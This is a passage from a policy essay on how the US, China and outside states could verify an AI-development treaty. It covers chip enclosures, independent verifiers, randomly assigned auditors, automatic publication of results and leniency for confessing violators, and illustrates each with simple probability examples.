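| Nested enclosures | Holds if the rival's enclosure is strong | Fails if inspectors ignore tampering | Holds if the vendor made only one enclosure |
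| Enclosures built for each other's chips | Holds if the rival's enclosure is strong | Fails if inspectors ignore tampering | Fails if the vendor made the enclosure |
| Factory sampling | Usually catches large batches | Fails if the blocs control the sample or the tests | Holds for large batches if someone else chooses and tests the sample |
| Several suppliers | Holds if one supplier is outside the bloc | Fails if the suppliers coordinate | Holds unless the host reaches every supplier |
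| Neutral data centre | Holds if the rival secures the chips | Fails if the blocs avoid re-running suspicious work | Depends on who employs the staff |
| Traffic fingerprints | Holds if the rival demands records | Fails if nobody demands records | Holds if the checker supplies the parts it relies on |

Every design can fail if both blocs cheat, but some are much harder to defeat than others. The blocs have to plan something together or sign a document to defeat matched processors. The enclosures or the traffic fingerprints may fail if each bloc just avoids looking too closely, as the superpowers did for years. A country outside both blocs is therefore better off with a device that locks automatically than with one that relies on an inspector, provided that the two blocs cannot change the device's rules in private.

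### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than these designs. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the White House said the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel was in addition to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

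In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models and that the new channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

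An alert channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not verify anything. Each government would report incidents involving its own models and decide what to disclose. Other countries would learn nothing unless Washington or Beijing told them. The two governments could also use the channel to settle an embarrassing incident privately, as the Cold War superpowers did with radioactive debris, though there is no evidence that either intends to.

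The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails".

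The clearest outcome concerned military AI. Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rival could hardly check this promise without access to military command systems. Aarne and Petrie discuss using FlexHEGs to verify that new military AI systems can act only in defence, a related idea that they call one of the most speculative in their report.

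Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. As of early December 2026, the two countries have not announced any verified limit on AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper on how the two countries might check each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and set out three approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology in a way that both trust. They caution that some mechanisms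 are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. Such an arrangement might still leave every other country unable to check either of them.

### Why start with only two countries?

The new dialogue includes only the United States and China, and there are good practical reasons to start with them. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their whole paper as an answer to how these two governments would verify a bilateral agreement. They add that concentrating AI chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a larger coalition, also treats suspicion between these two as the most acute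 problem, and says the agreement could collapse if members suspect one another of hiding chips.

The technology is also easier with two parties. Aarne and Petrie think their matched designs would work best with two blocs, each of which trusts its own members. If every approver has to sign new rules, adding approvers slows agreement, and the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

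The strongest argument for a two-country process may be current politics. Trump has rejected global rules but accepted talks with Xi, so the realistic choice for now may be between a two-country process and none at all. Even countries that dislike the arrangement could benefit if it prevents an accident or a war.

But the United States and China cannot build the hardware entirely by themselves. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. These chips currently come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines. Inspecting production will require cooperation from countries outside the dialogue, which could ask for something in return.

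Other countries already have reason to want a say. The November chip restrictions also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, so an American decision about China affects businesses elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie recognise that smaller states may see little reason to join an agreement whose rules only powerful states approve. They suggest letting a group of smaller states act as one approver. That group could refuse to sign a permissive version meant only for A and B, though it could also block stricter rules the rest of the world wanted.

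The smaller states would probably need to ask for this early. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the factory installs the keys identifying the approvers in each processor during assembly. If the first few million devices have keys only for the US and China, adding another approver later could mean modifying or replacing them.

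## Choosing who verifies an AI treaty

A smaller country could get a role in verifying a US–China agreement, but the role would be useless if the country saw only what the two powers sent it or couldn't risk annoying them. The nuclear, chemical and industrial cases help show what an outsider would need.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could see the violation | Who gained from silence | Who suffered | Who could have spoken | What broke the silence |
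|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive leaks from nuclear tests | The superpowers; sometimes Japan or Canada | Both superpowers, because both had leaks | Possibly countries downwind and people near the test sites | The superpowers, and neighbours with instruments | The likelihood of a Japanese announcement in 1965; American politics in the 1980s |
| Israel's bomb | Israel and American intelligence | Israel and the Nixon administration | Israel's neighbours, and countries that relied on American warnings | The United States, with proof; Egypt, without it | Press reports, which Washington did not confirm |
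| Late destruction of chemical weapons | International inspectors, who informed every member | Nobody, since the delays were public | Mainly members that wanted the deadline kept, such as Iran | Any member | The late states gave notice themselves |
| False pollution audits in Gujarat | The factories and their auditors | The factories and their auditors | People living near the factories | The regulator, which lacked reliable measurements | Engineering colleges that repeated the measurements |
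| Alleged diversion of AI servers to China | The defendants and the buyer | The defendants and the buyer | The US government, whose export rule was at stake | The manufacturer's compliance team and government inspectors | A federal investigation; its starting point is not public |

Japan was probably the most effective outsider in the table, although it did not have to accuse anyone. Canada's evidence was nearly as good, but it had a close ally to protect. Egypt was willing to speak but had no proof. The compliance team could stop shipments, but it allegedly had less power than the colleagues who wanted the shipments to go ahead.

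### Four tests for a candidate

Each of these outsiders had some of what it needed. Negotiators could ask four things about any state, company or body that wants to hold a layer of verification:

1. Does it lose when either main power cheats, including when both do?
2. Can it observe the violation without their help?
3. Can it publish what it finds without their consent?
4. Can it withstand their retaliation?

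The two powers may fail the first test when both cheat, so the treaty needs another verifier that the cheating would harm. Who would be harmed depends on the violation. For example, a country with no AI industry may have a lot to fear from a secret military model but nothing to fear from a slightly late safety report.

The second test is harder to pass in AI than it was in nuclear testing. Japan could collect debris from Soviet tests in its own air, but training a model leaves no comparable trace. An outsider will therefore need access to the inside of the data centres, and passes the test only if the treaty guarantees that access and the hosts cannot quietly withdraw it.

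To publish its findings, a verifier needs a legal right to speak and evidence that other governments will believe. To judge how vulnerable a candidate is to retaliation, negotiators would have to look at who buys its exports, who defends it, and who funds it.

### Two AI powers and three outsiders

Suppose that A and B, the two leading AI powers, agree to limit the size of training runs. Three others might help verify the limit: a state whose factories supply both with chips, a large state with no frontier AI of its own, and an international secretariat. The table covers the case where A and B are both cheating.

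| Candidate | Does it lose? | Can it observe? | Can it publish? | Can it withstand retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Perhaps, but its own gain may be larger | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may fear a counter-accusation |
| Chip-supplying state | Yes from an accident, but it profits from chip sales | It knows how many chips it made, but not what they are doing | Yes | Poorly, if it needs A's protection or B's market |
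| Large state without frontier AI | Yes | Poorly, unless the treaty gives it access | Yes | Fairly well, if its trade is diversified |
| Secretariat | Only in reputation | Yes, if its inspectors have guaranteed access | Only if the treaty allows it | Poorly, if A and B pay most of its budget |

Nobody passes all four tests, but the outsiders have different weaknesses. The chip supplier's records might show that A bought a million chips, while inspectors count 940,000 in A's declared data centres and 20,000 in its scrapyards. Somebody should then ask where the other 40,000 are. The supplier could, but it may not want to upset a customer that also defends it.

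Suppose the supplier has a 60% chance of noticing the cheating and, if it does, a 30% chance of reporting it. It would then report the cheating 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. The large state has a 10% chance of noticing and, if it does, a 90% chance of reporting, so it would report the cheating 9% of the time. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is 1 − (0.82 × 0.91), or about 25%.

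Now suppose that the supplier's records go automatically to the large state. The large state's chance of noticing rises to 60%, and it exposes the cheating 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. This is more than twice as often as before, even though neither state has become more willing to expose cheating or better at detecting it on its own. The records have to be sent automatically because a nervous supplier could otherwise withhold them. They help less if A or B can make its own chips.

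### A seat for states that joint cheating would harm

A seat for the large state would need to come with access to the raw readings and some say in which devices and records the inspectors check. Ideally, the state could also demand an inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right like this. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not, and the accused country must admit the inspectors, according to Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013). Refusing to admit them breaches the convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency's special inspections are much harder to start, because they require either a special report from the inspected state or a judgement by the agency that the state's information is inadequate.

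No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to demand an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one has to openly accuse another, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It might be better for an AI treaty to give each outside state a few routine inspections a year, which the state would be expected to use and would not have to justify.

Having more parties verify a treaty means more people could leak secrets. If each party has a 5% chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with two parties and 23% with five. Daley argues that states worried about espionage restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance and leads to demands for more access. Adding parties would probably make this cycle worse. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that a host can check what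 inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but he says that whether this can work against a hostile state is conjecture.

Extra parties can also block decisions. If each party has a 90% chance of approving an urgent rule change, two parties will both approve it 81% of the time, but five will all approve it only 59% of the time. However, an outside state could have the right to observe and speak without being able to stop A and B from tightening the rules. It should probably be able to stop them from loosening the rules in private.

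The most serious weakness is that the outsider may depend on a great power. Choosing one state that depends on A and another that depends on B does not solve this, because when both powers are cheating, neither wants the cheating reported. States with varied trade and their own defences are better candidates. Several smaller states could also share a seat and publish under a common name, so that a power seeking revenge would have to punish all of them.

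### Vendors chosen by lot

The treaty could randomly assign the companies that supply sensors or audit data centres, and pay them from a common fund. Both measures were part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat much more honest.

Governments will not want a randomly chosen company near their most secret computers, so they will ask for the right to reject some companies. Suppose one of ten approved vendors is lenient. A lottery picks it 10% of the time. If the government being inspected can reject three vendors, it will reject strict ones, and the chance of drawing the lenient one rises to one in seven, or 14%. If it can reject eight, the chance is 50%. Negotiators could therefore allow a few rejections without raising this chance much, if they fix the number in advance.

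The outside states should worry more about who writes the list of vendors. If A and B approve all ten, the lottery may end up drawing only from companies that neither power fears. To prevent this, the outside states could nominate some of the ten.

The fund should be fairly easy to run. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, partly because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to confirm that nobody is misusing the resources. A power might stop paying when it dislikes a report, but each could pay several years' fees in advance, which would give the fund time to find money elsewhere. This arrangement does not protect a vendor's other sales in the host country, so the list should favour vendors with few sales there.

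Random assignment is also more expensive and puts the host's secrets at greater risk. Each new vendor has to learn the site and get security checks for its staff, and the old vendor leaves knowing the host's secrets. Longer assignments would reduce both problems but give the host and vendor more time to become friendly.

### Releasing results automatically

Much of the silence in the earlier cases depended on an official's power to withhold a document. A treaty could remove that power by requiring every result to be released on a fixed date unless a large majority of members voted to delay it.

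If the secretariat publishes results for every host each quarter, no government would have to make the accusation. A would not have reported anyone, so B would have less reason to retaliate against it. The regular schedule also helps, because readers would notice if a quarterly report on B were missing.

False alarms are a practical problem. Suppose the instruments run 10,000 checks a year and wrongly report a violation in 0.1% of them, which is 10 false alarms a year. If one real violation also occurs that year, and the instruments have a 90% chance of catching it, only about 8% of the alerts will be genuine on average. Publishing every alert would discredit the system within a year or two.

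A second check that also catches 90% of real violations but repeats only 1% of the false alarms would cut the expected number of false accusations from 10 to 0.1, and about 89% of the remaining alerts would be genuine. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. The host could have 30 days to explain itself before the result goes to all members, as long as neither the host nor its rival could extend the deadline.

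Automatic release would also publicise violations that other states might copy, the danger that Carnegie and Carson described. The secretariat could reduce this risk by publishing its conclusion without technical details that would help others cheat, and by announcing a response at the same time. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences it should have.

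Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, called enforcement the principal weakness of the nuclear non-proliferation system because it requires agreement in the UN Security Council. He proposed that members decide beforehand how to classify future violations, so that they could respond faster. If A and B are the violators, though, the response cannot depend on them. The chip supplier might agree to suspend deliveries to any host with an unexplained violation. It would lose a lot of money, and other members might have to compensate it.

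### Confidential channels for intelligence

Some evidence will come only from sources outside the treaty's own instruments. For example, an intelligence agency might learn about a secret data centre from an engineer, but be unable to publish what she said without getting her imprisoned.

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* gives an example from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders responded by destroying the graves and scattering the evidence. The international war crimes tribunal later developed ways to protect confidential material. American officials, who had been withholding intelligence, then supplied some that helped prosecutors indict Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević.

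The organisation receiving the intelligence has to keep it safe, check it, and publish a conclusion without revealing the source. Governments could remove the sensitive details and announce the rest themselves, but a claim is often hard to believe without those details, particularly when it comes from a rival. States probably wouldn't let a secretariat run its own spies, because it might use them against the states that created it.

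The best evidence that such channels work comes from nuclear inspections. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected data on intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

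This is encouraging, but the timing makes it hard to isolate the cause. In a draft chapter of their book, Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible. It could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and some states less interested in nuclear weapons, regardless of how the agency handled its files.

A protected channel also helps only a government that wants to report. It lowers *s*, the cost of reporting in the reporting inequality. In the earlier example, A is complying, B does slight harm worth 0.5, and reporting costs 1, so A stays silent. If the channel reduces the cost to zero, A reports. But when A gains 5 from its own cheating and loses 3 from B's, silence is worth 2 and reporting is worth nothing even at zero cost, so A still stays silent. Carnegie and Carson likewise assume that states protect themselves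 and their friends and inform on rivals. They warn that governments can share or withhold intelligence to choose who comes under scrutiny.

The chip supplier may have the most use for such a channel. Carnegie and Carson's theory covers commercial secrets as well as intelligence, and a list of who bought which chips is a valuable secret. The supplier could give the list to a few analysts in the secretariat without revealing its customers' plans to their competitors.

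Secrecy creates problems for everyone else. When someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer seriously unless it vetted and handled outside information carefully. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes harsher criticism from people who had worked at the agency, who said it had no transparent process for confirming that intelligence was authentic and no established process for sharing it with the accused state. A country could therefore face a charge based on forged documents it had never seen.

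Leaks seem less common than one might expect. Carnegie and Carson's interviews and research suggest that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, although one official admitted that members expected a few states to hack some of his organisation's systems. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors, but still considers it critical to verifying arms control.

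### Immunity for the first to confess

A confidential channel does not help if both powers prefer to stay silent. Competition authorities have faced this problem for decades with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Every member knows about the crime and profits from it, so many authorities offer "leniency", under which the first company to confess pays a much smaller fine or none at all.

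Suppose two companies each expect to make another $30 million from a cartel. Investigators have a 20% chance of catching them, and each would then pay a $100 million fine. Each expects to lose $20 million in fines, so staying in the cartel is worth $10 million to each. Confessing is worth nothing, so both keep quiet.

Now suppose one company thinks there is also a 25% chance that the other will confess. Its chance of a fine rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 40%, and staying silent is now worth 30 − 40 = −$10 million, so it should confess. This calculation favors silence, because it assumes the company makes its $30 million whatever happens. The other company can work this out too, which makes it more likely to confess, and the two may race to the authorities. Distrust between colluders helps the enforcer here, and supporters of adversarial separation want distrust between rival states to have the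 same effect.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the effects of leniency using every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. Discoveries rose soon after the United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993 and later fell. This pattern is consistent with leniency first making existing cartels easier to detect and then deterring companies from forming new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, and the evidence for the European Union's first programme is weaker.

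Leniency applications fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 in member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, according to its report *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). They have since recovered somewhat, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. The OECD notes that a general decline in its enforcement figures could mean that fewer companies are colluding or that authorities are catching fewer of those that do.

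Confessions still start many cartel cases. In 2025, they started all three British cases and two of the European Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. The first company to confess in a car battery case reportedly avoided a $1.13 billion fine.

An AI treaty would lack much of what makes leniency work against cartels. According to a summary of an OECD discussion, leniency requires a real threat that investigators will uncover the cartel even if no member confesses. A and B will not fear discovery if they control all the layers, and immunity is worth little to them if nobody can punish them. The treaty would therefore need outside seats and automatic release before leniency could work.

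A violator that confesses might also keep what it gained. A company with immunity can still be sued by its customers, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Leniency is in decline… isn't it?* says the damages customers claim typically far exceed the fines. But a state that has trained a forbidden model can confess, promise to stop, and keep a copy. Even if inspectors delete every copy they find, the engineers will remember what they learned.

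Government A could plan its confession from the start. It could train its model, wait until B was halfway through training its own, and then report both projects. B would have to stop, while A would have immunity and a finished model. Companies have shown some signs of using leniency this way. *Who Cheats on a Cartel Agreement?* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2015) summarises Marvão's research, which found that the first company to confess tended to be the cartel's leader in the United States and a repeat offender in the European Union. In *Cartels and Leniency*, Spagnolo and Marvão warn that authorities may win many convictions with leniency while weakening deterrence. *Strategic leniency* (2020) considers companies that might report imaginary cartels to get their rivals fined.

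Immunity for states should therefore cover only the penalty. The confessing state would have to let inspectors delete the model, accept closer monitoring for some years, and delay comparable work long enough to lose its lead. These conditions must be lenient enough that states will still confess, but strict enough that the treaty doesn't reward whoever cheats fastest.

Immunity makes more sense for companies and individuals. An auditor who has signed false reports for a host is unlikely to come forward if she expects to go to prison, and she has no forbidden model that immunity would let her keep. She would also need a state outside the host's reach to protect her, and probably a job there.

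### Should a few powers enforce the rules, or should many countries watch?

Supporters of a small group can point out that exposure alone often achieves little. American accusations in the 1980s did not stop Soviet leaks, and a report by a large state without frontier AI might not stop A or B either. Only great powers can impose severe sanctions on each other. They will also share more with one rival than with thirty countries, and can agree on new rules faster as the technology changes. The superpowers' record against the spread of nuclear weapons suggests that a small group can protect many countries that have no say in it.

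Supporters of a wider group would answer that this protection covers only violations that the powers dislike. An outsider that cannot punish a government can still change its behaviour, as Japan did. Daley also says that his two-party agreement simplifies the analysis, and that a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

The two sides are partly worried about different violations. If the main danger is that A or B will secretly race for a decisive lead, the other power has the motive and strength to respond, and extra parties mostly add leaks and delay. If the danger is that both will tolerate each other's risky military projects, a treaty without outsiders offers little protection. Nobody can be sure in advance which will happen, so it seems sensible to let a few powers decide on enforcement while a larger group has the right to check and publish the facts.

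IFP, an American think tank, recommended a similar arrangement in 2026. The United States would use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes would work together on the technology. Those countries could give outside states the expertise to use a seat properly, but many of them are American allies, and China might reasonably refuse to treat them as neutral.

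### Starting with two parties

A treaty could begin with A and B and add others on dates written into the original text. Brazil and Argentina offer one precedent for combining the two kinds of checking, since their joint agency inspects both countries' nuclear sites alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. A schedule for an AI treaty might look like this:

| Time after signing | What changes |
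|---|---|
| Immediately | A and B check each other, and the secretariat stores sealed copies of all readings |
| 1 year | The chip supplier's sales records go to the secretariat |
| 2 years | Outside states receive new readings and help to choose samples |
| 4 years | Outside states can demand inspections and open the sealed copies |

The sealed copies would discourage cheating before the outsiders arrive. Suppose A could gain 5 by cheating in the first year, and would suffer a penalty of 10 if outsiders discovered it three years later. If A values each year 90% as much as the one before, the penalty is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 to it today. A would then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of discovery is above about 69%. That is a high threshold, and A might hope to leave the treaty before anyone opened the records, so a shorter schedule would be better.

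Negotiators also need time to find out whether the equipment works. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify the later ban on all nuclear tests. He thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

Once A and B are comfortable, they may postpone the later stages, and a promise to "consider" new members would do little to stop them. The factory could instead put the outside states' keys in every security processor from the beginning, with the keys inactive until the agreed date. After that date, the processors would accept looser rules only with an outside state's signature.

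A and B could still reject the schedule during negotiations or refuse to follow it later. The chip supplier has the best chance of holding them to it, because it can make future deliveries depend on their meeting each date. It would have to secure this condition before signing, while both powers still need its factories.
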